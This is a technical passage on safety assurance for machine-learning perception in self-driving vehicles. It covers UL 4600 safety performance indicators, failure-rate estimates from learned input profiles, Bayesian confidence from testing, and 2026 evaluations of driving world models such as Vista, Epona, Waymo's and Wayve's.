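UL 4600 suits a generator best in its treatment of assumptions. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) explains that a figure such as "1% missed detections on camera 1" isn't an indicator by itself, because it lacks a threshold for how good the camera has to be. Once the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to repair the safety case.

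An indicator differs from the runtime monitors described earlier, which stop one aircraft at one moment. Many violations require no action by the individual vehicle and become visible only in the records of a whole fleet. According to Edge Case Research, the questions for an indicator include whether the safety case's assumptions are true and whether field data look as expected. Both questions apply directly to a generator.

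The first two columns below follow Ratiu and colleagues' account of the 2023 edition. The third applies each provision to a generator and is not part of the standard.

| Provision | Content | Application to a generator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4.3.2 | Use indicators to support evidence about aspects that are difficult to reproduce | Measure coverage in service, because no test collection reproduces every real image |
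| 6.5.1.3 | Estimate remaining risk from leading metrics, and recalibrate them against lagging ones | Check whether missed objects become more common when coverage falls |
| 9.1.4.6.3 | Link indicator data to the configuration that produced them | Record the generator, network and camera versions with each distance |
| 14.6.2.2 | Consider updating indicators when software changes | Recompute coverage for a new generator or a new r |
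| 16.1.1 | Include indicators in the safety case | Attach one to the coverage claim |
| 16.2.2.6.2 | Don't rely on lagging indicators alone | Count uncovered images as well as crashes |
| 16.3.1, 16.3.2 | Collect violations and use the data to improve the product | Add uncovered images to the generator's training data and repeat the proof |

A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, while a leading indicator should warn of harm before it happens. Coverage is a leading indicator because the network may still handle an uncovered image correctly.

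### From missed frames to a crash rate

A coverage threshold is arbitrary until someone connects it to the risk of a crash. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, propose taking this connection from the risk model behind the safety case. For perception, Salay and colleagues give a template that does so by multiplication. For each dangerous scenario,

crash probability ≤ exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

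Exposure is the probability that a given moment ends such a scenario. The misperception rate is the probability that the scenario contains a hazardous sequence of errors, and the crash rate is the probability that a scenario with such a sequence ends in a crash. The template divides the misperception rate among "perception-only" conditions, such as lighting, which affect the sensor data but not how the vehicle drives. Its lowest level consists of error rates for single frames.

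Their case study concerns a LiDAR-based detector that processes ten frames a second in a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Simulation showed that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can cause a collision. The car's tracking software drops a vehicle only after nine missed frames in a row, so a hazardous sequence needs at least 14 misses in an approach of at most 55 frames.

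| Scene | Share of frames | Test frames | Missed | Upper bound on misses | Bound on the chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 3.5% | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

Salay and colleagues weight the last column by how common each scene is and get a misperception rate of about 1 in 10,000. They assume that intersections are 500 metres apart, that each has a stopped car, and that every hazardous sequence ends in a crash. This gives at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or one crash in about 126 hours of driving at ten frames a second. The calculation demonstrates the method, but a bound that high would not justify putting a car on the road.

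Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the bound, although the detector missed a smaller share of vehicles in them than in ordinary scenes. This is because the sample of 67 frames leaves a wide margin of error. Glare on a wet road is also rare, and a project that collects few images of it will get a similarly loose bound however good its detector is.

A conditional certificate would support the frame-level claims at the bottom of the template, which Salay and colleagues support by testing. The bound on frame errors follows deductively from the proof and the adequacy claim, and the coverage measurement is inductive evidence for the adequacy claim. When developers retrain the detector, they have to repeat the proof, but they can keep the coverage evidence if the camera and generator are unchanged, because the distance from a camera image to the generated set doesn't depend on the detector.

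Two features of the template need care when it is applied to glare. The figures in the last column assume that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this fails for a car with an unusual surface, which the detector may miss in every frame. It may also fail for glare, which can last for a whole approach. If a miss in one frame always meant a miss in all of them, the bound for crowded scenes would be 11% instead of 0.2%. The second feature is the template's treatment of perception-only conditions. A wet road reflects the sun but also lengthens the braking distance, so it isn't a perception-only condition, and fewer missed frames are enough to cause a crash.

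### An indicator for wet-road glare

Suppose that a camera-based detector does the same job, with a certificate that covers every image within r of a generated one. The safety case then relies on an assumption about glare:

(5) In approaches to a stopped car in wet-road glare, on average at most a fraction ε of the camera images are farther than r from every generated image of the same scene.

The project has to choose ε. The numbers here are invented, except those from the case study. At 40 km/h the car passes 80 intersections an hour. If 2% of the approaches have wet-road glare, the car encounters it 1.6 times an hour. Weather records can help estimate this share, but multiplying the frequencies of wet roads and low sun would be wrong wherever the sun tends to come out after evening showers.

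Suppose also that on a wet road, missing 11 of the 55 frames in an approach is enough for a crash. The certificate rules out misses on covered images, so at least a fifth of the images in a hazardous approach must be uncovered. If the average share of uncovered images per approach is ε, then at most a fraction 5ε of approaches can have a fifth or more uncovered. The calculation doesn't assume independent frames, so this holds even if the glare lasts for the whole approach. The car therefore has at most 1.6 × 5ε = 8ε hazardous approaches an hour.

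With ε at 0.1%, the bound is one crash in 125 hours, which is far too high for a car that relies on the camera alone. If a second sensor misses the stopped car in at most 1 in 10,000 of the approaches in which the camera fails, the bound falls to 8 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, or less than one crash in a million hours. The 0.1% threshold is justified only together with the claim about the second sensor, which needs its own evidence and its own indicator.

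To measure the indicator, each vehicle saves one randomly chosen image from every approach in wet-road glare. It should recognize these approaches from the clock, its position and heading, and a rain sensor, because the camera might miss the worst glare. Engineers later use the vehicle's recorded movement to work out where the stopped car was, then search for the closest generated image of that state, as in the recall measurement for taxiing. An incomplete search may cause a false alarm but won't hide a gap.

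The threshold also has to allow for chance. In 10,000 independent approaches, a true share of 0.1% would give ten uncovered images on average. The data support the claim with 95% confidence only if at most four images are uncovered, and refute it with similar confidence only if 16 or more are. For a safety claim, the indicator should count as violated at five, because a developer that reacts only at 16 would keep relying on the assumption when the data don't support it.

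Ratiu and colleagues divide the response into changes to operations, to the system and to the safety case. For glare, the operator could immediately lower the speed limit after rain when the sun is low, or keep the fleet off roads that face the sun. If the operator suspends driving in glare altogether, the safety case still needs an argument for a car that meets glare mid-trip, as in the snow example. Meanwhile, engineers look for the cause, which might be a new road surface or a scratched lens. If the generator needs more glare images, they retrain it and prove the property again over the larger set. Raising r until the new images count as covered would return the indicator to an acceptable value, but the certificate would be valid only if the proof also holds at the new r.

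### What the indicator can miss

A violated indicator falsifies its claim, but as Ratiu and colleagues point out, the claim can also be false when the indicator is not violated. Measuring distance between images pixel by pixel makes this likely. In a grey image of 640 by 400 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.04 per pixel gives a distance of about 20, so a project might set r to 20. A stopped car that fills 30 by 25 pixels and differs from the bright road by 0.2 contributes a distance of only about 5.5. A real image with the car is then well within r of a generated image of an empty road. Glare makes this worse by reducing contrast.

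A missing car undermines the proof as well as the indicator. If the verifier shows that the detector reports an empty road for every image within a distance of 20 from the generated one, it has shown that the detector misses the car. Requiring a match from the same scene prevents this only if the recorded scene is correct. If every sensor on the vehicle misses the stopped car, the vehicle's approach to it never enters the sample. People therefore need to label some randomly chosen glare images, including ones in which the vehicle reported nothing. The team could also measure distance separately around each object, so that a large area of matching road can't outweigh a missing car.

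A fleet average can hide a local failure. The share can be 0.05% overall but much higher on one hill that faces the evening sun, and a vehicle that uses that hill every day would then have a much higher risk than the fleet average.

Ratiu and colleagues suggest watching for an indicator high in the safety case that fails while those beneath it hold. In this example, the fleet might record more emergency braking in glare although coverage stays within its threshold. The team should then conclude that pixel distance predicts missed cars poorly and replace the measure, even if nobody has found an uncovered image.

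### Who sets the threshold

Little in UL 4600 seems to prevent a developer from setting ε at 5% instead of 0.1%. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, which leaves the definition to whoever writes the case. The standard's scope statement does not specify what level of risk society should accept. A developer could choose a threshold that its generator already meets, monitor it faithfully and report no violations.

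The standard addresses this partly through independent assessment, which has limits. According to Koopman's answers to common questions, the assessor must be independent but may work for the developer, and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The substantive technical assessment draws on expertise within the development team. Koopman was describing the first edition, and UL has revised the standard twice since, so a project should check the current wording. Such an assessor would notice a coverage claim with no threshold, or a threshold with no derivation, but might well accept a derivation that starts from a poor target.

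Traceability is still useful because it lets an assessor translate a technical threshold that few outsiders could judge into a crash rate that they can compare with other vehicles. In the glare example, an assessor who follows the calculation will see that an ε of 5% implies up to one crash in 25,000 hours, even with the second sensor.

Field feedback is a stronger check, because the developer doesn't control the weather or the road. Repeated crashes in glare would discredit the safety case whatever threshold it contained. But this check comes late. If every intersection had a stopped car, collecting 10,000 glare approaches would take 6,250 hours of driving, or about eleven weeks for ten cars driving eight hours a day. It would take longer on real roads, where many intersections are clear. During that time, the assumption would rest on images the developer collected before release.

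## Failure-rate claims that rest on a learned model of the inputs

Images collected before release can support a failure rate such as 0.1% only if they occur in the same proportions as the vehicle will meet in use. The operational profile specifies those proportions, and reliability engineers used such profiles long before they assessed neural networks. Littlewood and Wright describe operational testing as running sequences of test cases with the same statistical properties as real use. For a perception network, the profile is a distribution over images, which nobody can write down, just as nobody can write down the set of images that show a stop sign.

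Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, learn the profile from data and calculate a failure rate from it. Unlike the generator in the taxiing proof, their learned model must therefore supply the frequency of each kind of image as well as the range of images.

### A failure rate as a weighted sum

The method, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced, estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input it receives. It divides the input space into small cells. Let pᵢ be the probability that an input falls in cell i, and eᵢ the probability that the classifier is wrong on an input from that cell. The overall failure rate is then

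(6) R = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₘeₘ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traffic-light classifier's inputs fall into three cells. Daylight makes up 90% of images and has an error rate of 0.01%, dusk makes up 9% and has a rate of 0.1%, and low sun makes up 1% and has a rate of 5%. The overall error rate is 0.068%, and low sun contributes almost three quarters of it.

Real cells are much smaller, because each should have a single correct label. Dong and colleagues measure the smallest distance between inputs with different labels in the data and make the cells smaller than that. They estimate pᵢ with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. They estimate eᵢ by drawing random points inside the cell and counting the errors. If a cell contains data with different labels, they count the classifier as wrong on the whole cell, which is suitably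 pessimistic.

Most cells contain no data, and so no labels. For these cells, Dong and colleagues treat the majority label among the classifier's own outputs as correct. This is the weakest step in the calculation, because if the classifier gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, its estimated error rate there is zero.

### From points to images

An image space has too many cells to list. Even the small 128-pixel taxiing images would have about 3 × 10³⁸ cells if each pixel could only be dark or light. Density estimation also fails in so many dimensions, because almost every image is far from every other.

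Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by using a variational autoencoder. As *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) explains, the encoder maps an input to a lower-dimensional latent space, and the decoder generates new inputs from samples of that space. Dong and colleagues estimate the density in the latent space, where similar images should lie close together. They sample small neighbourhoods around images in the data instead of listing every cell, then average the neighbourhoods' error rates, weighted by the estimated density.

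This makes the calculation feasible but limits it to the neighbourhoods of images already collected. A condition missing from the data gets practically no weight in the sum, so the classifier's errors under that condition don't count.

The experiments applied the method to synthetic two-dimensional points, where all the cells could be listed, and to standard image benchmarks, where the cells had to be sampled. They also covered simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The experiments show that an engineer can carry out the calculation, but they don't test whether the predicted failure rate matches the rate in long service.

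In the results of *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (2021), the first version of this work, each upper confidence bound equals the mean plus 1.96 times the figure listed as the variance. The usual formula uses the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. When the variance is small, the standard deviation is much larger. For example, a variance of 0.000004 gives a standard deviation of 0.002. Unless the column actually contains standard deviations, the bounds are too low.

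### The safety argument and its assumptions

The safety argument uses hazard analysis and fault trees to derive a requirement on the classifier from a safety target for the whole vehicle. The estimated failure rate R is evidence that the classifier meets this requirement. Dong and colleagues provide templates for the lower part of this argument and state the assumptions behind the estimate. The table lists the main assumptions. The right-hand column applies them to road and runway cameras and is not from their paper.

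| Assumption | How it can fail for a camera |
|---|---|
| The data are a random sample from the operational profile | Developers deliberately collect extra images of rare or difficult conditions |
| All inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct label, and the data show how small is enough | A distant pedestrian may change only a few pixels |
| In every cell, the classifier does better than random guessing | An unfamiliar condition can make it wrong throughout a cell |
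| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Real variation, such as a shadow, changes many pixels together, unlike random noise |
| The estimates of pᵢ and eᵢ are independent | Both are poor in the same places, where data are sparse |

Dong and colleagues admit that the random-sampling assumption may not hold, since developers usually balance their training data across classes. A project can satisfy this assumption more easily than the others, by collecting a separate set of images during normal operation.

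### Getting the frequencies right

A failure rate, unlike the proof behind a conditional certificate, depends on how often the generator would draw each image. Suppose low-sun images make up 2% of real images but only 0.5% of the learned profile, and the network errs on 10% of them and 0.1% of the rest. The learned profile gives a failure rate of 0.15%, while the true rate is 0.30%. A coverage test would not detect this error, because the generator can produce every kind of low-sun image.

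If the true probability pᵢ of every cell i is at most c times its learned probability qᵢ, the true failure rate is at most c times the estimated rate. In the example, c is 4 because low sun is four times as common in reality as in the model.

Overstating how common a dangerous condition is does much less harm than understating it. If the learned profile gave low sun 10% instead of 2%, the combined share of the other conditions would fall from 98% to 90%, and c would be only 1.09. A team that is unsure of a dangerous condition's frequency should therefore overstate it. If qᵢ is zero for a condition that occurs, no value of c is large enough. A claim about frequencies therefore includes a claim about coverage, and is harder to support than a claim about coverage alone.

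Checking the learned frequency of a rare condition takes a lot of data. A condition that occurs in 0.1% of images will appear about three times in 3,000. Three appearances are compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.29%, so a sample of that size gives little evidence about whether the learned frequency is right.

A proof reduces this burden because it sets eᵢ to zero in every cell where it succeeds, so the frequencies of those cells don't affect the sum. The frequencies still matter for cells without a proof, such as the 182 of 400 in the lane-marking study. If the proof succeeds in every cell, only the uncovered share ε remains, which a team can estimate by counting.

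### How many images a small uncovered share requires

To count uncovered images, the team takes fresh camera images and searches for the generated image closest to each, as in the recall measure for taxiing. If a fraction ε of real images is uncovered, the probability that n independent images are all covered is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when ε is about 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3. So if all n images are covered, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the uncovered fraction is below 3/n.

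With 3,000 images, the bound is 0.1%. If one image is uncovered, the team needs about 4,740 images in total for the same bound.

A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a bound of 0.1% allows up to 36 uncovered images an hour on average. Aviation targets for the worst failures are around one per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, testing that rate directly would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 10,000 aircraft flying day and night for 34 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing can't establish such rates for software because the amount required is impractical.

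A certificate doesn't avoid this if the argument counts every uncovered image as a failure. At ten images a second, one uncovered image in a billion hours is one in 3.6 × 10¹³. Supporting that figure takes about 10¹⁴ images, which a camera would need the same three billion hours to record. The certificate's advantage is that retraining the network doesn't invalidate the coverage evidence, whereas a direct test would have to start again.

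### Images from the same journey

The 3/n rule requires independent images, but consecutive images from a drive are not independent. If one is covered, the next almost certainly is too, because the road and the light have barely changed. At ten images a second, 3,000 images span only five minutes of driving, which may not include conditions the car meets soon afterwards, such as low sun.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of such dependence. Besides the failure rate, it has one extra number, the probability that one failure is followed directly by another. Applied to coverage, with s as the probability that the image after an uncovered one is also uncovered, the model gives

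(7) P(no uncovered image in n) = (1 − ε) × (1 − (1 − s)ε / (1 − ε))ⁿ⁻¹

If s equals ε, the images are independent and (7) reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ. If s is 0.99, uncovered images come in runs of 100 on average, which is ten seconds of glare. A run of 3,000 covered images then gives a bound of only about 9%, and the team needs a run of about 300,000, or more than eight hours of driving, to restore the 0.1% bound.

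As s approaches 1, the probability in (7) approaches 1 − ε however large n is. In that limit, either the whole drive is covered or none of it is, so recording for longer adds no evidence. Salako and Zhao reach the same conclusion about the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant. Even if the system fails on more than one demand in 10,000, its probability of passing every test can be as high as 0.9999 when the tests are strongly correlated.

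Salako and Zhao point out that the model can't represent dependence over longer periods, such as bad weather that is more likely at certain times of year. Eight hours of driving in June give no information about conditions in December, whatever the value of s. It is therefore safer to treat the journey as the unit, as in the argument fragment for taxiing, and to spread the journeys over the year.

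Dong and colleagues face this problem when they move from a failure rate per image to one for the vehicle. They consider only the frames in which the vehicle first sights an object, and treat those as independent. This avoids counting one object hundreds of times, but objects that the vehicle passes on the same evening are still seen in similar light, so those frames may not be independent.

### From an uncovered image to an accident

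As in the wet-road glare example, an uncovered image need not cause an accident, because the network may still process it correctly or a second sensor may catch the error. If the argument includes evidence of this, the requirement on ε is less strict.

If the 36 uncovered images an hour come in runs of 100, there are 0.36 runs an hour, or about one every three hours. If the network misreads enough of the images to endanger the vehicle in one run out of ten, and an independent second sensor fails to prevent the accident in one of every 10,000 such cases, there are 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour. This is ten million times lower than the rate of uncovered images, but still 3,600 times higher than one accident in a billion hours.

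A real argument would have to estimate the figure of one run in ten from uncovered images, and the second sensor's failure rate from moments when the camera has failed. A second camera would help little in low sun, while a radar might be unaffected.

Butler and Finelli argue that when the required failure rates are extremely low, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. There is even less reason to expect independent failures from two networks trained on similar images. There is more reason to expect them from sensors that work on different physical principles, but heavy rain can degrade a camera and a LiDAR at the same time.

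### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it. They may know how earlier versions performed or have verified a simple backup system. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge by starting from a probability distribution over the failure rate and updating it with test results. But when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the starting distribution, which nobody can justify in detail.

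Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for a few statements that the evidence supports. Out of all the starting distributions that agree with them, it uses the one least favourable to the claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal g, and for a tiny lower limit below which the rate can't fall. After n miles without failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most b is then at least

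(8) θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The formula applies when b is greater than g. In the worst case, all the remaining doubt, 1 − θ, falls on failure rates just above b, where it takes the most driving to distinguish an unacceptable vehicle from an acceptable one.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more fatal events per mile than human drivers. Classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

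The same formula works for coverage. If a team is 90% confident that at most one image in 100,000 is uncovered, it needs about 750 independent covered images, instead of 3,000, to claim that at most 0.1% are uncovered. If it is only 10% confident, it needs about 5,200. A strong prior belief cuts the number of images by a factor of four, which is useful but tiny compared with the gap between 0.1% and one in a billion. No number of covered images will support a bound below the one in 100,000 that the team started with. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes, combining tests with other evidence helps with extreme targets only if that evidence justifies very strong prior beliefs.

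A 90% confidence in a generator would be hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, because engineers can verify those by conventional methods and compare them with similar systems in service. Generators have no comparable service record. For now, prior evidence is more likely to support confidence in a backup system of this kind than the claim that the generator is adequate.

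Evidence from one place also transfers badly to another. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city and then moves to a second. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the claim there requires another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it requires 170 million, far more than in the first city, because the strong belief that the car had met its engineering goal applied only to the first city. A similar problem would arise if a generator were tested on one airport's runways and then used at another airport.

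The approach can also account for doubts about whether the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor assign, for example, a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests. Confidence then rises with the first failure-free tests, reaches a peak and eventually falls towards zero, because a longer perfect record makes it more plausible that the tests were all of the same easy kind. Likewise, an assessor who sees a million covered images should ask where the car was driving, since the images may all come from similar, easy conditions.

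*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred can regain 95% confidence after enough further successes. If the assessor knows which kind of failure it was, but has assumed a lower limit only for the two failure rates combined, worst-case confidence drops to zero and never recovers. This is because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never fails in that way, and if it never does, the one failure shows that this monitor isn't good.

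With a separate lower limit for each kind of failure, confidence can recover, but slowly. After about 900 billion successes and one failure, the monitor would need around 10 trillion more successes, roughly a thousand times as many as the analysis without failure types requires. Leaving out the failure types therefore makes the claim look stronger, even though both calculations are "conservative". When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest.

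A coverage log that records only the number of uncovered images has the same defect, because ten scattered images and ten from one foggy junction give the same count. The log should therefore record the condition and the journey for each image. Salako and Muhammad also assume that someone has correctly determined whether each output was a failure. Their results hold only between significant software updates or changes in the environment, unless they are extended to account for such changes.

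## Two 2026 experiments on whether realistic images make valid evidence

A coverage log needs a measure of how well a generated image stands in for a real one, but developers of generators mostly measure visual quality. Two 2026 studies tested whether visual quality predicts the properties a safety case needs. One compared the video quality of two learned driving simulators with how well they followed driving commands. The other compared real images with generated counterparts to check whether a perception network relied on the same parts of both.

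### A simulator that is itself unverified

The generators in the taxiing and braking proofs draw one image for each state, and equations of motion supply the next state. A world model does both, taking recent camera images and an action, such as a left turn, and generating the next stretch of video, including the movement of other traffic. A developer can connect driving software to the model, let it drive through the generated video, and record whether, for example, the car turned the corner without a collision.

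Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that this reverses the usual order of trust. In conventional simulation, engineers write the physics and sensor models and check them against measurements, so the driving software is the untested part. A world model is also a learned network. Nobody specified its physics, and the futures it generates never happened, so there are no recordings to check them against. If the generated video ends in a collision, or lacks one it should contain, either network may be at fault.

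Their argument applies less to simulators that rebuild a recorded scene in three dimensions, because a developer can compare the rebuilt scene with the original recording, at least near the camera's path.

A further problem is that world models learn mostly from recorded driving, which shows how a scene changes only after the actions that drivers took. Drivers rarely brake hard on an empty road or steer towards an oncoming lorry. If the software under test does either, the model has to extrapolate, and the video may look just as convincing. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. It is a particular problem in safety testing because dangerous software takes actions that careful drivers avoid. A model trained on cars that stay in their lane might generate video of a car staying in its lane even when the software steers out of it, and the faulty software would pass.

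### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a world model should reach in order, adapting two ideas from established simulation practice. The first is that a simulator has to be good enough for a declared use rather than as realistic as possible, and the second is that its developer has to declare the limits within which it is valid.

| Level | What it supports | Evidence required |
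|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks plausible, which supports no verdict | Scores for visual quality and consistency over time |
| L1, action-robust | The generated world responds to actions, and different actions have different results | Tests in which the video varies systematically with the command |
| L2, envelope-declared | The verdict holds within declared conditions and for a declared length of time | The range of training conditions, a time limit on drift, and a mechanism that detects and refuses inputs outside the range |
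| L3, failure-attributable | The developer can tell whether the simulator or the software caused a failure at or beyond the boundary | Known signs of failure outside the range, and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the range, good results in simulation predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

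L1 is a weak requirement, because a model that always turns the car half as far as commanded would meet it. L2 is the first level that compares the model's reactions with the real world. The boundary at L2 also differs from an ODD, because engineers can write "no snow" into an ODD, but a world model's range is set by what its training data contained, which someone has to find out. A safety case would need to show that the ODD lies inside this range.

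The requirement at L4 seems too weak for some purposes. A simulator whose crash rate was exactly half the real one for every version of the software would correlate perfectly with reality. A developer could safely use it to choose the better of two versions, but not to claim that the crash rate is below a limit. Oefinger and colleagues present the five levels as a first proposal and leave open whether they are sufficient and in the right order.

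### Vista and Epona on 400 clips

The test of the lower levels used two openly available driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), both of which accept a path for the car to follow. It used 400 clips from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, with 50 for each of eight manoeuvres.

The standard score at L0 is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A pretrained network converts each video into a list of features. If the features of the real videos have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and those of the generated videos have μ₂ and Σ₂, then

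FVD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score means that the two collections are more alike. The formula compares collections and never matches a video with the command that produced it. If a model turned left whenever it was told to turn right, and right whenever it was told to turn left, its FVD could be excellent.

For L1, Oefinger and colleagues used a network from an existing benchmark, ACT-Bench, to estimate the car's manoeuvre and path from video, then compared the estimates with the command.

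| Measure | Better if | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVD | lower | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD with features more sensitive to motion | lower | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Same kind of distance, computed on the car's paths | lower | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Share of clips with the commanded manoeuvre | higher | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | lower | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share of clips ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | higher | 0.08 | 0.28 |
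| Time before the average distance exceeds 1.8 m | higher | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Epona followed commands better than Vista, although Vista made the better video. Both models followed commands much better than chance (one in eight for the manoeuvre), so both reached L1. But even Epona ended more than 3 metres from the commanded endpoint in 72% of clips. Both were poor at starting and stopping, which would be a serious weakness in a test of emergency braking.

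The difference in following manoeuvres is well established. With 400 clips per model, it is between about 14 and 28 percentage points, allowing only for sampling error. Vista's advantage in FVD is only 5%, and Oefinger and colleagues give no margin of error for it, so the claim that Vista looks better rests mostly on the motion-sensitive version of the score. The procedure also differed between the models, since Vista's videos came from the benchmark's own release and Epona's came through an adapter that translated the commands. To check the scoring, Oefinger and colleagues reproduced Vista's published result. On real clips, the estimated path was off by an average of 0.77 metres, much less than the difference between the models.

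Comparing two models can show that video quality and command-following sometimes diverge, but not how often. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) provides a second example, from the developers' own figures. They ran an existing vehicle detector on video generated by their driving world model and scored how well the detections matched the vehicles they had requested. A version from an intermediate stage of training had an FVD of 31.7 and a detection score of 0.221. The finished model, with a faster but cruder image decoder, had a worse FVD, 45.4, but a much better detection score, 0.376. Anyone choosing between them by FVD would have picked the version whose detections matched the requested vehicles less well. *DrivingGen* (2026), a benchmark for driving world models, points out that generic video measures overlook imaging factors critical for safety.

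The time limits should be read more cautiously than Oefinger and colleagues read them. They chose an error threshold of 1.8 metres, half the width of an American lane, so that the car would stay in its lane. But they applied it to an error averaged over the whole period as well as over clips. That average grew roughly in proportion to time, at 1.06 metres per second for Vista and 0.53 for Epona, so the error at the end of the period is about twice the average. At its limit of 3.2 seconds, Epona's car would typically be about 3.4 metres from where it should be, almost the width of a lane, though some of that error may be along the road rather than across it.

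These limits are also short compared with how long developers run such simulations. NVIDIA's tests of driving software last 20 seconds. Even the visual quality of the video deteriorates over that time. FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five in the better of two versions.

Most of the ladder remains untested. Oefinger and colleagues measured only one part of L2, the time limit, and they measured it against the commanded path instead of a real car's movement. They did not check either model's reactions against real physics, and neither model had a mechanism for refusing unfamiliar inputs. They did not test L3 or L4, which require records of real failures and outcomes that more computing can't supply.

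### Developers' evidence from real driving

Companies that operate vehicles have such records, so they could supply the evidence for L4. Few have published it.

Waymo (2026) announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates both camera and LiDAR data, for scenes as rare as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can also use it to ask "what if" questions, such as whether a car that yielded could safely have driven on. No recording can confirm the answer, because the car did yield. The announcement includes example videos but no comparison with real outcomes. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo cites internal benchmarks for the model's realism and points to its safety record of ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. In the same article, Philip Koopman, who helped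 write UL 4600, asked, "Where's the ground truth?" The safety record is good evidence about the cars, but little evidence of whether a car that passes a test in the world model would pass it on the road.

The British company Wayve has said somewhat more about real driving. James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that in early studies, tests in the GAIA-3 model closely mirrored real driving results and five times fewer synthetic tests had to be rejected, but doesn't give the number of drives, the measure of agreement or the size of the errors. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on a project called DriveSafeSim. Zenzic, a British organisation for self-driving vehicles, lists a framework for evaluating simulation fidelity across the ODD among the project's aims, which suggests that the partners regard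 the question as open.

Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, measures the realism of its simulator, Waabi World, by recreating a recorded drive, letting the same software drive again, and comparing the two paths. In *Simulator realism*, Waabi's founder, Urtasun (2025), calculates the realism score by subtracting the average relative distance between the paths from one and multiplying by 100, and reports 99.7%. Urtasun is right to define realism by how the truck drives rather than by how the images look.

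The score is hard to interpret. According to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the company compares snippets of about 20 seconds, and 99.7% means an error within 10 centimetres for every 30 metres travelled. A truck at 30 metres per second covers 600 metres in a snippet, so an error that grew in proportion would reach 2 metres, more than half a lane. An average also hides rare failures. A simulation that was completely wrong in one snippet out of 500 and perfect in the rest would still score 99.8%. Since every snippet starts from a real drive, the test provides little evidence about manoeuvres the trucks have never made. Jamie Shotton, Wayve's chief scientist, told TTNews that the significance of the result was unclear without technical details.

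*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports video-quality scores for a model from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi on a benchmark's 118 driving videos. The model averaged 78.0, the highest of seven, and the runner-up averaged 77.4. The average combines measures such as smooth motion and a consistent background, so it is evidence for L0 but not for L4.

Xiaomi's training data address the action-coverage gap to a small extent. They include 12,000 counterfactual clips from public sources, such as vehicle collisions, alongside 5.4 million ordinary driving samples. Comparing the model trained with and without those clips would show whether they improve its predictions of the outcome of a bad manoeuvre.

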